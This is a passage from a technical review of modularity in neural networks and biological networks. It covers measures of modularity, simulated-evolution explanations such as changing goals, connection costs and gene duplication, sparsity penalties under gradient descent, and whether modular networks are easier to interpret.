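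Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) made a more recent comparison in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, using networks that sort photographs into 100 categories. They divided a hidden layer of 512 neurons into four groups. One version of the training encouraged weights to concentrate inside the groups. Another made the groups compete for each image and kept only the most active group on.

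They then measured how much one could learn about an image's category from which group was most active, on a scale from 0 to about 1.39. They also removed each group and recorded how much accuracy fell on its "own" categories (those for which it was usually the most active) and on all the others.

| Training | Information about category | Accuracy drop, own categories (points) | Accuracy drop, other categories (points) | Difference |
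|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.036 | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Clustered weights | 0.049 | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Competing groups | 0.649 | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |

Clustering the weights barely made the groups' responses more specialised, while competition made them much more so. But clustering doubled the difference in the effects of ablation, which competition hardly changed. Rossigneux and Haroun emphasise the first result and conclude that clustered weights do not lead to specialised groups, but their own ablation results are less negative. However, a few groups in the clustered network were the most active for most categories, so part of the 21.9-point difference could reflect a group that matters more for every category.

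### Strong weights that cancel

Q and the n-cut treat a large weight as a strong connection. Rescaling a neuron can change its weights without changing what the network computes, but even correctly scaled weights can be misleading, because the signals they carry may cancel. Suppose neurons p, q and s are in one group and neuron r is in another, with

r = ReLU(5p − 5q + 0.1s − 0.5)

Suppose also that p and q always have the same activation, and that s is either 0 or 10. For example, if p and q are both 3, they contribute 15 − 15 = 0. The weak connection contributes 0 or 1, so r is 0 when s is 0 and 0.5 when s is 10. The two strong connections make up 99% of the absolute weight between the groups, but they always cancel, so only the weak connection affects r.

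The first group's strong connections don't affect the second group in normal operation, but they disrupt it if a single neuron is damaged. With s at 10, setting q to zero raises r from 0.5 to 15.5, and setting p to zero instead lowers r to 0. Setting both to zero leaves r at 0.5. Whether these connections count against modularity depends on whether a module has to work separately only in normal use or also when its neighbours are damaged.

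The example is artificial, but training produced something similar in the inhibitory weights of the fully connected network in *The Neural Division of Labor*.

### Information shared without communication

If weights are unreliable, an obvious alternative is to measure how much information two parts of a network share. Mutual information does this for any two quantities B and C:

I(B; C) = Σ p(b, c) log₂[p(b, c)/(p(b) p(c))]

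The sum runs over all pairs of values. The result is the number of bits by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about C, and it is zero if the two are independent. The result depends on the network's activity, so connections that cancel each other out do not affect it.

But parts can share information without communicating. Suppose an input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and neurons B and C each copy it. B and C have one bit of mutual information, although no connection joins them. Similarly, if one group of neurons estimated people's height from photographs and a separate, unconnected group estimated their weight, the groups would share information because taller people tend to be heavier.

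Subtracting what both parts have in common with the input does not solve the problem. In an ordinary network without random noise, the input determines every activation, so no uncertainty about B or C remains once the input is known. The corrected measure would be zero even if B performed a long calculation and C depended on the answer.

In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) trained recurrent networks of 40 neurons to remember two independent bits while penalizing the estimated mutual information between the two halves of each network. All 20 networks learned the task. The modularity of their activity, calculated from correlations between neurons, averaged 0.30, compared with about zero without the penalty.

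The weights became modular less reliably, and their Q stayed below 0.1 in 10 of the 20 networks. In a representative failure, one half of the network performed the whole task and the other half produced mostly noise. This also keeps the mutual information between the halves low, so a low value does not show that both halves have a function.

In a second task, separating two mixed signals, Tomoda and colleagues also trained networks without a penalty on large weights. Modularity was 0.38 for the activity but only 0.01 for the weights. This is good evidence that activity can divide without a matching division in the wiring, although correlations alone do not prove that the halves have separate functions.

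### Overwriting the sender

In 2008, Ay and Polani proposed a measure that replaces observation with intervention. Their "information flow", as *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) presents it, is

I(B → C) = Σ_b p(b) Σ_c p(c | do(b)) log₂[p(c | do(b)) / Σ_b′ p(b′) p(c | do(b′))]

Here do(b) means setting B to the value b whatever the input is, and p(b) is how often B normally has that value. Without the "do", the formula gives ordinary mutual information. If B and C both copy the input, overwriting B does not change C, so the flow is zero. If C copies B instead, the flow is one bit.

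Some interpretability researchers have suggested using nearly the same measure on neural networks. Their proposal amounts to applying resample ablation to B and expressing C's response in bits. This tests how C would respond if B's signal did not match the input, so it can detect B's contribution even when the input normally determines B completely.

However, information flow can miss a decisive signal. In the digit task of Béna and Goodman, one module has to send the other a bit B, which is 1 if the second digit is odd. Let C be 1 if exactly one of the digits is odd. Changing B always changes C, but if the first digit is equally likely to be odd or even, C is 1 half the time whatever value B has, so the flow from B to C is zero.

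Holding the first digit fixed would give the correct answer of one bit, but researchers would have to know in advance which parts of the input to hold fixed. Holding the whole input fixed fails, because B then has only one normal value and the flow is zero again. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) makes this objection and instead proposes cutting the connection from B to C and feeding C an independent value drawn from B's normal range. Comparing the system's behaviour before and after the cut gives one bit in the digit example.

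*Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) studies another measure, based on how much an intervention changes the uncertainty about C. In the digit example, that uncertainty is one bit both before and after the intervention, so this measure is also zero. Researchers who replace weights with information measures still have to choose among them, because they can give different values for the same connection.

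Turning any of these into a modularity score would also take a lot of computation. The 50 neurons in Béna and Goodman's networks can be divided into two groups in more than 500 trillion ways. For each division, researchers would need to estimate probabilities for whole groups of neurons. Even if each neuron's activation is sorted into just ten levels, a group of 25 neurons has 10²⁵ possible states, far more than any experiment could sample. Researchers would need an approximation, such as the separate network that Tomoda and colleagues trained to estimate mutual information.

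### Modules as feedback loops

In *Modularity of biological systems*, Kadelka, Wheeler and colleagues (2023) similarly object that the usual search for densely connected groups treats a gene network as static, although its function depends on how gene activity changes over time. They propose a definition based on feedback, in which a module is a largest possible set of genes that can all influence one another, directly or through other genes. Connections between two modules can run in only one direction, because connections in both directions would merge them.

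Like Ahnert and Fink, Kadelka and colleagues modelled genes as either on or off, with a fixed rule that updates all the genes at once. Such a network ends up in a steady state or repeating cycle, called an attractor, which often represents a type of cell or behaviour. They proved that one can work out all of a network's attractors from its modules. One first finds the attractors of a module that receives no input from the others, then how the next module responds to each of those attractors, and so on.

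For example, take two modules, each with two genes that copy each other's previous state. Each module has three attractors: both genes stay off, both stay on, or they alternate. If the modules are independent, the whole network has ten attractors: nine combinations, plus one more because two alternating modules can be in step or out of step. Now suppose that one gene in the second module can switch on only if a particular gene in the first module is also on. If the first module is off, the second ends up off. If the first is on, the second can have any of its three attractors. If the first alternates, the second can stay off or alternate in step with it. The network then has six attractors instead of ten.

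Of 122 published models of gene networks, 113 had at least one module with more than one gene, but only 30 had two or more such modules. Kadelka and colleagues note that researchers may tend to model one cellular function at a time, which would make multiple modules look rarer than they are.

The definition has an advantage over Q because it links structure to behaviour by a theorem and needs no search for a best score. But it is of little use for most neural networks. An MLP has no feedback, so each neuron would be its own module, and the same is true of a single pass through a transformer. When a language model generates text, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, creating a loop that would join nearly all its neurons into one module.

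In Béna and Goodman's networks, a single connection in each direction merges all 50 neurons into one module, even though specialisation was strongest with so few connections. If all the connections ran one way, there would be two modules, however many connections there were. To have several large modules by this definition, a neural network would need feedback within groups and no route back from later groups to earlier ones. Even then, the theorem describes the states in which a network finally settles, and Béna and Goodman's networks ran for only two to five time steps, which may be too few to settle.

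## What makes networks become modular?

Several processes can make a network modular, and most do not require modularity to bring a direct advantage. In simulated evolution, modules have appeared when the goal kept changing, when connections were penalized, when one network had to produce several patterns of activity, and when networks grew by copying their own parts. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* divides such explanations into those where modularity brings a selective advantage, for example by helping a population adapt, and those where it is a side effect of something else. The side-effect explanations are more likely to apply to artificial neural networks, because gradient descent lowers the current loss regardless of how easily the network could learn a different task later.

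### Goals that keep changing

Simulated evolution normally produces non-modular networks. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) explains that these are far more numerous than modular solutions and usually more efficient. Even a population that starts with modular networks soon loses them, because there is almost always a new connection between modules that raises fitness.

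In 2005, Kashtan and Alon suggested that living networks are modular because their environments keep changing. They ran simulations in which the goal changed repeatedly but always combined the same sub-goals, a regime they called modularly varying goals. In one experiment, they evolved circuits of NAND gates, simple components whose output is 0 only if both inputs are 1. The circuits had four inputs, and the goal alternated between

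G₁ = (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)

G₂ = (X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W)

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Both goals need the same two XOR results and differ only in how they combine them.

When the goal stayed fixed, the normalised modularity Qm averaged 0.12, so the circuits were hardly more modular than randomised ones. When the goal switched every 20 generations, Qm averaged 0.54, the same value that Kashtan and Alon calculated for the transcription network of *E. coli*. A typical circuit had 10 gates under the fixed goal and 11 under the switching goal, where the gates formed two XOR modules and a third module that computed AND or OR. After each switch, only a few connections had to change.

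Kashtan and Alon also evolved small neural networks with an eight-pixel "retina", four pixels wide and two high. Under the fixed goal, a network had to report whether both the left and the right half contained certain patterns, and Qm averaged 0.15. When the goal alternated between "left and right" and "left or right", Qm averaged 0.35. The effect was much smaller than in the logic circuits.

The shared sub-goals were essential for modules to evolve. Switching between randomly chosen goals usually left the population poorly adapted and produced no modules. Modules also disappeared soon after the goal stopped changing, because connections between them could make a network fitter for a single goal. Networks evolved under switching goals also contained network motifs, which networks evolved under fixed goals mostly lacked. A changing environment can therefore make motifs common even if selection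 never acts on the wiring pattern itself.

Switching goals also made evolution faster, especially for hard goals. In later simulations of logic circuits, the speed-up grew roughly as the 0.7th power of the time evolution needed under a fixed goal. If one goal took 100 times as long as another when fixed, its speed-up from switching was therefore about 25 times as large.

### Attempts to repeat the retina experiment

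In 2022, a group of AI safety researchers tried and failed to reproduce the retina result. Their networks stayed non-modular whether or not the goal switched, and changing the mutation rate, population size or selection method did not help. Their setup differed from the original in some details, such as the rule for choosing which networks reproduce. They had not yet tried the logic circuits, where the original effect was largest.

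They suggested that repeated switching between the same two goals selects for networks tuned to that particular switch. A tangled network might, by chance, need even fewer changes than a modular one to go from "and" to "or", and selection would produce it after many switches. Modular networks would then have an advantage only when the change was new. To test this idea, they proposed drawing each goal at random from a large set of goals that share the same sub-goals, so that no switch occurred often enough for networks to become tuned to it. They also acknowledged that their search might have been unable to find modular solutions.

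An earlier experiment counts against the idea that networks generally become tuned to the switch. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) used the same retina task, with almost the same mutations as Kashtan and Alon. Switching between "and" and "or" did raise modularity in their simulations when the goal changed quickly enough, but the effect was weak when it changed slowly.

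The retina result therefore appears in at least two independent programs, but it is fragile, which makes it a weaker general explanation of modularity in biology. For it to apply broadly, natural environments would have to change often enough, and in ways that recombine the same sub-goals. Clune and colleagues note that nobody knows how many do.

### Bacteria in constant and variable habitats

Parter and colleagues looked for the effect in living organisms by comparing the metabolic networks of 117 bacterial species. They sorted the species' habitats into six classes, from the most constant to the most variable. Bacteria that depend on a host, such as *Buchnera*, which lives inside aphids, were in the most constant class, and soil bacteria were in the most variable. The correlation between habitat variability and Qm was 0.63.

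Species in variable habitats also tend to have larger networks, which could produce a correlation even if variability had no effect. When the researchers reduced every network to 60 substances, the correlation was still 0.59. But when they removed the effect of size statistically, it fell to 0.24, which corresponds to about 6% of the remaining variation in Qm. The classes were also uneven, with 105 of the 117 species in three of them and only three species from soil.

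Comparing *E. coli* with *Buchnera* shows how a constant environment could merge modules. *E. coli* makes a substance called AICAR in two separate pathways, one that produces the amino acid histidine and one that produces purines, which are components of DNA. When its surroundings supply histidine, *E. coli* can turn down the histidine pathway, so it can't depend on that pathway for AICAR. *Buchnera* constantly makes histidine for its host, so its purine production can rely on the AICAR made along the way, and the two pathways have partly merged.

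The example is plausible, but the overall correlation has not held up. Takemoto repeated the comparison in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (2013), using 115 bacteria and the same habitat classes. The correlation was 0.31 with an early version of the reaction database and −0.03 with an updated version. The 0.31 is not directly comparable with the original 0.63, because Takemoto used a rank correlation and drew edges by following carbon atoms through each reaction. Both new figures come from the same method, so the difference between them must come from the updated data.

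On average, the update added 59% more substances and 69% more edges to each network. In species from variable habitats, many of the new edges joined substances that were already in the network, which tends to blur the boundaries between modules. In host-dependent species, more of the new edges belonged to newly discovered pathways, which can form modules of their own. Qm therefore fell most in the species from variable habitats, which had seemed the most modular.

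Takemoto cites another analysis, by Zhou and Nakhleh, that also found no correlation. Habitat variability could still matter, since six broad classes are a crude measure of how often a bacterium's needs change. But the original correlation probably came from gaps in the database, so these bacteria no longer provide good evidence for modularly varying goals.

### Costly connections

Connections take material and energy to build and maintain, and long ones delay signals. Clune and colleagues tested whether selection for fewer, shorter connections could produce modules even if the goal never changed. They evolved networks on the fixed "left and right" version of the retina task, with 50 runs per condition, 1,000 networks per run and 25,000 generations. In one condition, selection depended only on performance. In the other, it also favoured networks with a lower connection cost, defined as the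 sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Performance still mattered more, because connection cost affected selection only a quarter of the time.

| Result | Performance only | Performance and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in different modules | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| Separate nodes that correctly answer the left and right sub-questions | 0% of runs | 39% of runs |
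| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

The two rows on adaptation include only networks that already performed perfectly, so better performance at the start does not explain the difference. Selection for low cost produced networks that adapted faster, although the simulation did not reward fast adaptation.

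Clune and colleagues searched for good networks with every combination of cost and modularity to find out why performance alone does not lead to modules. They found perfect networks at almost every combination, including both modular and non-modular ones, so selection for performance does not favour modularity. But the lowest-cost perfect networks were all highly modular, so adding a cost moved the population towards them.

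Part of the rise in Q comes from sparsity, because sparse networks tend to have higher raw scores. Clune and colleagues found that networks with low connection costs were more modular even among randomly generated networks that could not do the task. A connection cost also raised Q on a task with no separable parts, reporting whether any four pixels were on. But the increase was smaller than on the normal retina task, and sparsity alone does not explain why the modules matched the left and right halves so often.

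Sparsity also has to be selected for. When Clune and colleagues left out the connection cost and instead made mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one, the networks became neither sparser nor modular. Selection for performance presumably kept replacing networks that had lost useful connections.

The exact form of the cost mattered less. Counting connections instead of measuring their lengths gave similar results, as did shuffling the inputs' positions so that left and right pixels were no longer grouped. Another research group found that a connection cost also led to modules in computer chip designs. It is less clear that genes face such a cost, though Clune and colleagues hypothesize that the DNA near a gene has room for only a limited number of transcription factors.

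### One network, several patterns

Many biological modules seem too stable to be explained by a changing environment. The genes that divide an insect's body into segments, for example, have similar functions in many species. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, proposed that modules form because the same gene network has to produce different patterns of activity in different parts of the body.

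They simulated networks of ten genes, each either active or inactive. Each gene's next state depended on how the other genes activated or repressed it, and a network produced a pattern if its genes settled into that pattern of activity. For 500 generations, selection favoured networks that could produce pattern I. For the next 1,500, it favoured networks that could produce both pattern I and pattern II from different initial states. Five genes had the same activity in both patterns, and the other five were active in one pattern and inactive in the other.

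Modularity rose in most of the 200 populations after the second pattern became necessary. In one example, the best network's normalised modularity increased from −0.1 to 0.7. The genes that stayed the same formed one module, and those that switched formed the other.

This happens because connections between the two sets of genes cause interference. Suppose gene A has to be active in both patterns, while gene B has to be active in pattern I and inactive in pattern II. If B activates A, the connection helps A in pattern I but not in pattern II, where A has to be active without B. A network without that connection can produce both patterns more reliably.

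The controls support this explanation. Modularity did not rise when selection favoured only pattern I, or when all ten genes had to switch. In the second case, the networks still evolved to produce both patterns, but they had no constant genes to protect from the switching ones. Adding a third pattern created more groups of genes that changed together, and modularity rose further. Unlike the modules that evolved under switching goals, these modules lasted as long as selection favoured both patterns, and were still present 10,000 generations later.

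But the effect depends on the search algorithm. *Why don't the modules dominate* (2018) re-examined the same problem with standard genetic algorithms and found that modular networks, when they appeared, were relatively rare. The original simulations did not include recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents. Specialisation can therefore favour modular networks without making them dominant in the population.

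*On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (Espinosa-Soto, 2018) compared specialisation with sparsity in simulated gene networks. Having few connections was neither necessary nor sufficient for modules, but it amplified the effect of selection for additional activity patterns. This fits the retina experiments reasonably well, since a connection cost raised modularity more when the task had separable parts.

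Samal and colleagues found something similar in metabolism. They sampled random metabolic networks with the same number of reactions as *E. coli* and required each to support growth on between one and 89 carbon sources, such as sugars. Networks that could support growth on more carbon sources had more modules, and more of their reactions belonged to a module. The sampling involved neither a changing environment nor selection for modularity.

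Their definition of a module, as a set of reactions whose rates stay in proportion, probably explains part of this. A new food often needs its own chain of reactions to connect it to the rest of metabolism, so more versatile networks tend to contain more chains. Versatility also doesn't fully explain modularity, because *E. coli* was more modular than even the most versatile random networks.

### Modules from copying

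Networks can also become modular through the way they grow. Cells sometimes duplicate a gene by accident. The copy at first interacts with the same partners as the original, but mutations later remove some of these interactions. Ricard Solé and Sergi Valverde argued in 2008 that this duplication and divergence can make protein networks modular without any selection for modularity. Takemoto points out that their results were only qualitative.

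*In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks* tested the idea with the modularity score that other studies use. The simulation started with two connected nodes. At each step, it copied a random node with all its edges. It then removed edges until the original and the copy shared only 90% of their edges, each time deleting at random one of the two edges that linked them to a shared neighbor. After 300 rounds, the networks were more modular than expected by chance.

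Copying creates groups of nodes that share many neighbours, and later rounds of copying enlarge these groups. Degree-preserving rewiring destroys them, so the original network looks modular in comparison. The nodes in a group need not share a function. The study began from the observation that real protein networks are more modular than their rewired copies, yet the modules in the real networks show little sign of biological significance.

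Duplication can also create useful modules in neural networks. *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?* simulated networks that grew by occasionally replicating existing parts. Performance dropped after each replication and then recovered. Larger networks recovered more slowly, so natural selection might eliminate them before they did. The added modules all did similar tasks, so the simulation shows how a network can gain modules but not how those modules could acquire different functions.

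### Which explanations apply to gradient descent?

Duplication is the easiest explanation to rule out, because ordinary training changes the strengths of connections but does not copy neurons.

The 2009 study by Kashtan and colleagues is the closest link between changing goals and gradient descent. It uses a network so simple that one can solve it exactly. The network has two inputs, two outputs and a table A of four weights. It multiplies the inputs v by these weights, and the goal is to produce the outputs u. The fitness is

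F(A) = F₀ − ‖Av − u‖² − ε‖A‖²

Here F₀ is the highest possible benefit, ‖Av − u‖² is the squared error, ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and ε is a small number that sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Each weight moves in the direction that raises fitness, at a speed proportional to the slope. This is gradient descent on a squared error with an L2 penalty.

Suppose the goal is to turn the inputs (1, 1) into the outputs (1, 1). The two weights leading to the first output, a₁₁ and a₁₂, must add up to 1. A modular network would use weights of 1 and 0, so that the first output depended only on the first input. But weights of ½ and ½ incur a smaller penalty, because their squares add up to ½ instead of 1. A fixed goal therefore leads to a network that mixes both inputs.

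Now suppose the goal sometimes switches to turning (1, −1) into (1, −1), which requires a₁₁ − a₁₂ = 1. This goal alone would also lead to mixing, with weights of ½ and −½. But only the modular weights, 1 and 0, satisfy both goals, and repeated switching moves the network towards them.

If the switching is very fast, the network in effect maximises its average fitness over the two goals. The average squared error for the first output is

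½[(a₁₁ + a₁₂ − 1)² + (a₁₁ − a₁₂ − 1)²] = (a₁₁ − 1)² + a₁₂²

which is lowest when a₁₁ is 1 and a₁₂ is 0. The changes over time are then irrelevant, and training on both examples at once would give the same result. Ordinary gradient descent usually does this, because each step averages the loss over a batch of varied examples.

The simple model does not show that such training will make a deep network modular, because its second goal works by adding information that rules out every non-modular solution. A deep network can usually satisfy all its training examples in many non-modular ways. Averaging also fails when goals conflict. In the retina task, "and" and "or" require different answers when only one half contains a pattern. A network trained on both with squared error, and with no signal for which goal applied, would learn to answer halfway between yes and no in those cases.

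One informal experiment tested varying goals with gradient descent. Small networks learned either to add two numbers or to predict a weighted sum whose weights varied. The networks with the varying goal were about 20% less tangled by an improvised measure. This is weak evidence, because there were only about four runs per condition and the experimenter considered the measure unsatisfactory.

Connection costs are easier to transfer to gradient descent, because a penalty on the weights can serve as the cost. But the result depends on the form of the penalty. In the two-input example, weights of ½ and ½ achieve the first goal as well as weights of 1 and 0, so the penalty determines which pair training favors.

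| Penalty | Cost of ½ and ½ | Cost of 1 and 0 | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights (L2) | 0.5 | 1 | Mixed |
| Sum of absolute weights (L1) | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Sum of square roots of absolute weights (L0.5) | 1.41 | 1 | Modular |
| Number of connections | 2 | 1 | Modular |

The L2 penalty common in machine learning favours many small weights, whereas the connection count that Clune and colleagues used favours fewer connections, so "connection cost" can refer to penalties with opposite effects. The count is also awkward to use in gradient descent because it does not change smoothly as a weight shrinks.

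The learning algorithm matters too. According to Clune and colleagues, a 1992 study found that minimising connection length made simulated networks more modular during learning, but later work with other learning algorithms did not reproduce the result. More recently, Soligo and colleagues used a length penalty to produce separate modules in networks trained by gradient descent. When they kept raising the penalty after the modules had fully separated, the networks relied increasingly on information about the goal alone, and their performance eventually collapsed.

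There is also reason to expect gradient descent to differ from biological evolution. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) compared two kinds of mutation. Adding random numbers to connection strengths did not produce sparse or modular networks, except in special situations. Multiplying the strengths by random numbers produced modular networks when the goal was modular, because multiplication tends to keep weak connections weak.

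Gradient descent adds a small amount to each weight, but in a deep network it is in one respect more like multiplication than addition. Suppose a signal passes through two connections with weights a and b, so that the strength of the path is ab. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a. The path's strength then changes at a rate proportional to a² + b², so a path with two weak connections changes slowly. The results for random additions, which make gradient descent seem unlikely to produce modules, may therefore not apply to it.

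*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) argues that gradient descent tends not to find modular solutions, even for tasks with separable parts, and reports that adding a penalty modelled on the noise in real neurons led to modular networks. Earlier work by Filan and colleagues partly conflicts with this, because most of their image classifiers were slightly more clustered than shuffled copies even without a special penalty. But the clustering was weak, so both results are consistent with gradient descent producing a slight tendency towards modules that becomes strong only with some added pressure, such as a penalty.

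### Sparsity in networks that learn several tasks

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, tested whether penalties on weights make parts of a network specialise. They trained MLPs with three hidden layers of 300 neurons to do five calculations on two seven-bit binary numbers: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each network did all five at once and had a separate block of outputs for each.

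To find the weights that mattered for a calculation, they set each weight to zero in turn and measured how much the relevant outputs changed. They then kept at most the top quarter of the weights in each layer and set the rest to zero. The remaining subnetwork usually kept much of the network's accuracy on its own calculation and lost more on the others. Without a penalty, the subnetworks were large and less accurate on their own calculations. With a strong L1 penalty, the subnetworks were much smaller but almost as accurate as the whole network.

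Shi and colleagues also calculated a score, M, for how concentrated each important weight's effects are on a single calculation. Unlike the modularity score Q, M ignores whether the weights form connected groups. After 5,000 passes through the training data, the median M for the third hidden layer's weights was 0.28 without a penalty, 0.48 with a weak L1 penalty and 0.88 with one five times as strong. The first layer's weights remained much less specialised, so the calculations still shared their early processing.

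L1 and L0.5 penalties produced small, specialised subnetworks, while an L2 penalty of the same nominal strength produced larger, less specialised ones. This is roughly what the two-input example suggests, since an L2 penalty is smaller when a job is spread over many weights. An L1 penalty is the same either way in that example, but in a larger network it can remove weights that contribute little.

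The researchers also tested whether the subnetworks could be reused. To compute a(a + b), they used the addition subnetwork to calculate a + b, then gave the result and a to the multiplication subnetwork. This achieved substantial accuracy without further training, although they had to convert the intermediate results into clean binary numbers before multiplying. The test is better evidence of functional modules than the score M because it uses the parts in a new arrangement. Recombination also worked without a sparsity penalty, although the subnetworks were larger, so sparsity made the parts more compact but was not essential for reusing them.

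The separation between calculations was far from complete. In a related experiment with a strong L1 penalty, Shi and colleagues made one calculation count five times as much as the others during training. Even in the two most favourable cases, a subnetwork's relative accuracy was only about 16 to 19 percentage points higher on its own calculation than on the other four. Some of the remaining accuracy is easy to get by guessing, because the researchers scored each binary digit separately.

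The network's design also encouraged specialisation, because each calculation had its own outputs. This gave the later layers an obvious place to separate the calculations, and specialisation was indeed greatest in the deepest hidden layer. The researchers obtained similar results with logic tasks, pictures of digits and a very small transformer, but in each case they had defined the tasks in advance, whereas a language model has no separate outputs for grammar and arithmetic.

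The results are compatible with the earlier finding that image classifiers trained with an L1 penalty were no more clustered than their shuffled copies. A penalty can restrict each weight's effect to one task without sorting the weights into densely connected groups. The sparsity study is therefore evidence that L1 penalties promote functional rather than structural modularity.

### Specialisation without a connection cost

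Han and colleagues found that the neurons that matter most for grammar in large language models are mostly different from those that matter most for arithmetic. Developers do not normally train such models with an explicit connection cost, but many use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step and acts much like an L2 penalty. Shi and colleagues found L2 to be the least effective penalty in their experiments, so weight decay probably did not cause the specialisation.

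Some functional specialisation can therefore probably arise without a connection cost, even if such a cost can strengthen it. In the sparsity study, too, the MLPs' subnetworks were somewhat selective without a penalty, and adding one made them smaller and more selective.

The biological explanation based on several activity patterns seems to fit language models best. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner required each network to produce different patterns from different starting states. A language model likewise has to produce different outputs from different prompts with the same weights. Its training text mixes many kinds of task, but each passage usually contains enough information to identify the task, so the model can avoid the conflict between "and" and "or" in the retina experiment. If a neuron that helps with arithmetic disrupts grammar, gradient descent can lower the loss by weakening its effect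 on grammar.

This is an analogy, but researchers could test it. Interference should be worst when tasks need some of the same neurons to behave differently, so training should separate conflicting tasks more than tasks that can share processing. The number of neurons should also matter, as it did in Béna and Goodman's networks. A language model with spare capacity would then have less need to specialise, unless interference during training had already separated its tasks.

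Comparing language models trained with and without a sparsity penalty would show more directly how much the penalty matters. The models would need to reach similar accuracy, because a model under a strong penalty could be less specialised only because it had learned less. Results from GPT-2 Small and Pythia-410M suggest that neurons for a kind of task separate from the rest mainly when a model is learning to do that task.

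## Are more modular networks easier to interpret?

More modular networks are easier to interpret in some ways, but the evidence comes mostly from small networks and simple tasks. In one image classifier, a penalty on connections between modules made the circuits for individual classes smaller. In simple navigation tasks, researchers could work out what each module controlled and switch it off. Language models given the same kind of training have not developed modules with recognisable functions. Making networks sparse has improved interpretability more, but sparse networks are not necessarily modular.

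### How researchers measure interpretability

Soligo and colleagues point out that interpretability has no formal metric, so researchers rely on substitutes. A common one is circuit size, the number of connections left after researchers prune those a task doesn't require. A smaller circuit leaves less to explain, but its parts may still be hard to understand, and the count depends on the pruning method.

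Other studies look at how much the neurons in a group respond to the same input features. Researchers can also ask a person or a language model to describe what a part does, then check whether the description picks out the inputs that activate it. People who understand a part should also be able to predict what will happen when they overwrite it or give the network an unusual input. This test is more demanding than the others because a plausible but wrong explanation is less likely to pass it.

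### Do clusters make more sense than random groups of neurons?

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on image classifiers without having people inspect the neurons. They used spectral clustering, as Filan and colleagues had, and split each cluster by layer. For each resulting group, they drew 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

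They called a group important if switching it off reduced the network's accuracy, and coherent if its neurons responded to the same features. They tested coherence in several ways. In one test, they switched off the group and measured the difference between the largest and smallest drops in accuracy across classes, since switching off a group that handles only dogs should mainly reduce accuracy on dogs. In another, they generated an image to activate the whole group as strongly as possible.

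For each measure, they averaged 2x/(x + μ), where x is a group's score and μ is the mean score of its random groups. The table shows these averages converted to approximate ratios of x to μ, for groups found from the weights of the whole network. A ratio of 1 means no difference from random groups.

| Network and images | Accuracy lost | Difference between classes | Response to one image |
|---|---|---|---|
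| MLP, MNIST | 1.28 | 0.54 | 1.01 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 0.72 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.52 | 0.65 | 1.09 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.86 | 0.92 | – |

The typical group was more important than random groups in two of the five networks and less important in the other three. Highly important groups were still more common than expected by chance. Hod and colleagues measured this with −(1/n) Σ ln p_i, where p_i is roughly the share of random groups that scored higher than group i. The score expected by chance is 0.98, and the five networks scored between 1.29 and 2.54. The logarithm gives the most weight to groups that scored higher than nearly all their random counterparts, so the overall score can be high even when the typical group is not unusually important.

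On average, the groups were less specific to particular classes than random groups. They did better at responding strongly to a single image, especially when the researchers clustered neurons by correlated activity instead of weights. With that method, the best ratio to random groups for VGG on CIFAR-10 was about 2.2. But this result is partly circular, because neurons that tend to be active together are likely to respond strongly to the same image.

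Importance is also ambiguous, because a group of neurons can be important without performing a separate sub-task. If a cluster consists of near-copies of one neuron, as in the dropout networks of Lange and colleagues, removing every copy at once can do more damage than removing the same number of unrelated neurons. Hod and colleagues present their measures as a way to screen for groups that deserve closer study, since neither measure identifies what a group does.

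In *Inner Information Analysis Algorithm for Deep Neural Network Based on Community*, Lan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) took a step towards labelling communities by function. They divided the three hidden layers of a small digit classifier into 14, 15 and 10 communities and switched them off one at a time. Switching off one community in the first layer cut accuracy on the digit 3 by 32.57%, but it also significantly reduced accuracy on 1 and 2, so labelling it "the community for 3" would be too simple.

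### Training networks to be modular

Researchers can also reward modularity during training. Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced one of the first methods for doing this, brain-inspired modular training, in *Seeing is Believing* (2023). Each neuron has a position, and the penalty on a weight grows with the distance it spans, much like the penalty on connections in simulated evolution. The method also periodically swaps neurons to shorten strong connections. Its purpose was to make drawings of networks easier to read, and it revealed structure in small networks that had learned mathematical formulae.

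Soligo and colleagues adapted this method for their grid-world networks. Their penalty on a weight w is proportional to

log((d − d_s)|w| + 1)

Here d is the distance between the two neurons, and d_s is a constant that adjusts how much distance matters. Unlike an L1 penalty, this one favours a few large weights over many small ones. If d − d_s is 1, two weights of 1 give a total penalty of 1.39, while a single weight of 2 gives 1.10.

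To find the modules automatically, they started with the groups from a modified Louvain method and merged neighbouring groups as long as this raised a combined score. The score is higher when groups have most of their weight inside them and match groups found from correlated activity.

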